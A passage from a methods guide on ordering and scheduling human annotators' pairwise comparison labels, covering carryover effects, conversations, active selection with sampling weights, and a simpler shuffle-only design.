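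When annotators work at different speeds, the two labels for a comparison can also end up weeks apart. In the Setswana tweet project, Abdulmumin and colleagues found chance-corrected agreement of 0.98 on the 901 tweets that all three annotators labeled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. They recommend a set window for completing each batch. But the long gaps were mostly in later batches, when two annotators also showed signs of labeling automatically. The three annotators may also have labeled the 901 tweets in the same order, and therefore had the same carryover.

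Higher agreement therefore doesn't justify synchronizing annotators. The team could release two sessions a week, which keeps annotators within roughly the same period while each works in a different order. It should log the calendar date separately from the session number, since a slow annotator's fifth session may fall in the same week as a fast annotator's seventh.

### Conversations and active selection

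The turns of a conversation have to stay in order because the annotator needs the earlier ones for context. *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues, 2019) compares crowd workers' emotion ratings of speech clips presented in their original order or shuffled. Ratings made in the original order were closer to the speakers' own reports, although raters agreed with each other less.

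In the ordered condition, Jaiswal and colleagues kept the clips within each section of a recording together and shuffled the sections. A labeling team can do the same with conversations it has already collected, treating each conversation as one item in the balanced order. It can measure carryover from one conversation to the next, but not from turn to turn. If each conversation has four comparisons, only a quarter of the transitions remain, and the smallest detectable difference doubles to 7 points. In live conversations, the team can still randomize the order of assigned topics and which side each response appears on.

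Active selection is harder to handle because the software uses earlier labels to choose the next comparison. Suppose a sensitive comparison changes an annotator's label, and the software then chooses a harder comparison. The annotator's next label may differ because the comparison is harder, even if their judgment hasn't changed. A preplanned order of classes doesn't solve this, since the software still chooses the comparisons within each class.

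The remedy is to update the selection only between sessions. The software uses the labels available the night before to pick all 30 new comparisons, then puts them in a random or balanced order. Nothing the annotator does during the session can affect which comparisons come next. The selection is slightly out of date, but a few hours' delay probably matters little when a project lasts weeks.

The team should also give every comparison some chance of selection and record that chance, so that the labels can be weighted to represent the original pool. Weighting can't make up for a kind of comparison that the software could never choose. If half of the available comparisons are close, and the software is three times as likely to choose each close one as each clear one, close comparisons will make up 75% of the labels. After weighting, 12,000 of these labels will be about as informative as 9,000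 drawn evenly from the pool.

Finally, the team can reserve six of the 30 new slots in each session for comparisons drawn at random from the original pool. If agreement falls even on these comparisons, the selection of harder ones can't fully explain the decline. The reserved slots would supply 2,400 labels over the project, though they reduce the savings from active selection.

### A version that only randomizes

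A team that doesn't want to plan classes can shuffle each annotator's 300 comparisons, randomize which side each response appears on, and save the slot numbers. Without opening comparisons or repeats, the project needs 12,000 judgments instead of 13,200. If the shuffle covers the whole project, it also mixes model versions across sessions.

This version can still measure carryover. Excluding the first comparison in each session leaves 11,600 labels that follow another comparison from the same session. With four equally common classes, each class comes before about 2,900 of these labels, and the detectable difference is 3.7 points instead of 3.5. The team can define the classes after labeling, because the shuffle has randomized every feature of the previous comparison, but it should define them before looking at the choices.

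The main drawback is that estimates for rare classes are less precise. If 5% of comparisons are sensitive, one sensitive comparison will directly follow another only about 29 times in the whole project.

The simpler version also can't show how often annotators would repeat their own choices, or whether an individual's judgment of the same pair has shifted. Two labels from different people can't show either of these, because disagreement may just reflect different tastes. Restoring the two hidden repeats in each session would add 800 judgments, or about 7%.
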